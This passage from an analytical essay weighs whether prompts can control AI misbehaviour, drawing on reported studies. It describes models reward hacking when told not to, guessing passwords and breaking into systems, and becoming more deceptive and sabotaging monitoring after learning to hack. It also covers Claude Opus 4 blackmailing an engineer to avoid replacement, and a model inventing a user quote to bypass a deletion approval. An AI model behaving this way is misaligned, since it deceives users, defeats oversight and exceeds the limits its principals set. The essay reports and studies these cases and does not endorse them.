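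A supporter of the controllability argument could say that the original prompt asked for a high score and o3 delivered one, but this doesn't explain why o3 also cheated when told not to. METR points out that o3 earned no reward for its scores on these tests, so it had presumably learned to cheat during training, where cheating was rewarded. An experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, is consistent with that explanation. They fine-tuned o3 on information about what users, developers and a grading program each preferred, then tested it in cases where the human instructions conflicted with the grader. Rogero reports that o3 strongly favoured the grader, and did so more as training went on.

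### Newer models

Instructions seem to work better on some newer models. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives results for tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, so a model following instructions would have had to report that it could not do them.

| Impossible task | Model | Hacking rate without the instruction | Hacking rate when told not to hack |
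|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Programming | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Using a computer | Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Using a computer | Claude Mythos Preview | 13.3% | 3.8% |

Telling Mythos Preview not to hack cut its hacking rate by nearly half in programming and by about 70% in computer use. This is much more control than METR had over o3, but the model still hacked one in five programming tasks. In computer use, Opus 4.6 hacked more often with the instruction than without it.

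Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports further progress. In simulated conversations, Mythos 5.1 ignored explicit constraints less than earlier Claude models. During training, it earned a reward by cheating in about 0.06% of episodes on a large group of programming tasks, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier models. An automated check flagged attempts to get answers or hidden tests from outside the task far more often, in roughly 20% to 28% of episodes across recent models on the tasks they shared. Mythos 5.1 had the lowest rate. Anthropic cautions that whether such an attempt is wrong often depends on the context.

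Other 2026 results are less encouraging. Rogero cites METR's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often on METR's software tasks than any other public model tested in the same way. Rogero also found mixed evidence on whether more capable models cheat more: some tests show an increase with capability, one shows a decrease, and in several the trend depends on the company. So although Anthropic's models seem to be improving, nobody can assume that the problem will disappear as models get better. OpenAI similarly warns about its own tests in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

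### How cheating spreads beyond the tasks that rewarded it

Anthropic's system card also shows how a company can accidentally teach a model to misbehave. In a small share of computer-use training tasks, the model faced a login screen but had no password. Guessing common passwords such as "admin123" sometimes worked and earned a reward. Anthropic later tested its models on login screens in tasks that had not rewarded guessing, and every model tried to guess a password in every run. In about 20% of runs, Mythos 5.1 also tried more serious ways of breaking into the system.

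A second set of tests covered other tricks that training had rewarded, such as searching for files with the answers. Mythos 5.1 used such tricks in about 15% of runs on unfamiliar tasks. Anthropic then checked all its computer-use tasks and found that about half either rewarded hacking or left an easy way to do it. It removed those tasks from future training until it could fix them. Anthropic had tested new tasks for such flaws before using them, but the older models it tested them with were not capable enough to find some of the tricks.

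Anthropic's experience only partly supports Gurevych's 2024 claim that people can control the learning process of language models very well. Anthropic chose the tasks and rewards and noticed the problem fairly early in the training run, but it had not known what half of its computer-use tasks were teaching. A more capable model made this harder to foresee because it could find flaws that its predecessors had missed.

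Learning to cheat can also lead to worse behaviour than cheating. Rogero describes a 2025 Anthropic study in which models that learned to reward hack became much more likely to deceive people, interfere with monitoring and sabotage safety research. This resembles emergent misalignment, except that the bad behaviour came from reinforcement learning and not from bad answers that researchers had written. Reinforcement learning from human feedback removed the misbehaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks, so a developer who tested the model only by chatting would have missed the problem.

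One remedy, called inoculation prompting, is to tell the model during training that reward hacking is allowed. Rogero reports that it was more successful than training on human feedback. It may work for the same reason that training on insecure code did no wider damage when the code had an educational purpose. If the prompt permits the hack, the model is following instructions, so the training does not reinforce disobedience. Researchers do not fully understand why the method works, and later tests have found gaps in it.

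Prompts therefore matter a great deal here, as one would expect from the controllability argument, but the prompts that matter are the ones developers write during training. Users of the finished model cannot see those prompts or change their effects.

### Blackmail in an invented company

In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study of what models would do if harmful behaviour were the only way to achieve a goal. According to the highlights reprinted by beSpacific, the study tested 16 leading models from several developers. Each model worked for a fictional company with a harmless business goal, and could read sensitive information and send emails without asking anyone. In some versions the company planned to replace the model with a newer one, and in others the company's new direction conflicted with the model's assigned goal.

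Models from every developer turned to what Anthropic calls malicious insider behaviour in at least some cases. The best-known example, which Willison quotes in *Agentic Misalignment*, comes from Anthropic's earlier tests of Claude Opus 4. The model read emails implying that a new system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. It often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

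Conffab's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) describes a chart from the study that covers the four combinations of two conditions, a threat to replace the model and a conflict over its goal. The chart shows no problem when neither condition was present and warning signs when either or both were. This makes it unlikely that these models blackmail people at random. It also shows that a threat of replacement was not necessary, because a conflict over the goal could be enough.

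Nobody instructed the models to blackmail or harm anyone, but Anthropic had designed the situations so that a model could reach its goal or avoid replacement only by doing something harmful. Such clear-cut situations are rare in a real office. The study is therefore good evidence that models can choose harmful actions, but we can't reliably estimate from it how often they would do so in ordinary use. METR (2026) gave little weight to staged demonstrations like this when it assessed the risk in early 2026, and relied more on actual incidents and on cheating in tests. It still concluded that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions.

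### Whether the prompts called up the behaviour

In reply to claims that models scheme or deceive, Bonial and colleagues argue that many "strategic" behaviours come from "prompts that elicit particular priors" and do not reflect any agency in the model. On this view, a prompt about a secret affair and an approaching shutdown reads like the start of a thriller, and the model continues it.

This is a plausible account of the blackmail. The behaviour depended on the situation in the prompt, and stories in which someone uses a secret as leverage are common in any large collection of text. The account also doesn't require Claude Opus 4 to have feared being replaced. But the company in the story did not ask for blackmail, and a real inbox can contain both an affair and a plan to change software suppliers. If such emails can trigger blackmail without anyone intending it, explaining why the model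 misbehaved does not solve its owner's problem.

The reply is much less convincing for emergent misalignment, because the prompts were ordinary questions and only the weights had changed. It also does not apply to City 50337. That experiment involved no strategy or deception, but the prompt contained none of the evidence the model had used to infer the answer.

METR's tests fall in between. A visible scoring program may well have triggered a habit of cheating, as METR suggests, and this could explain why o3 cheated more on some tasks than on others. But the same prompt included an instruction not to cheat. If the model's behaviour depends on which patterns the prompt triggers, then the scoring program had a stronger effect than the instruction. Someone who accepts the reply would therefore have to conclude that instructions in a prompt are an unreliable way to control a model. Bonial and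 colleagues could also exclude these tests, and the blackmail, because their theory does not cover agents.

The reply is weakest for misbehaviour in everyday work, where nobody has built a scenario. Anthropic monitors how its staff use its models, and its system card describes a case in which Claude Fable 5.1 tried to get computing power that another job was using. Deleting that job required the user's explicit approval, and the model passed the check by inventing a quotation from the user, "Bypass limit for deletes please". Anthropic found such workarounds in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, and judged that they served the user's task rather than a separate goal of the model's. Bonial and colleagues may therefore be right that no agency was involved, but the model still fabricated permission to cross a limit the user had set.
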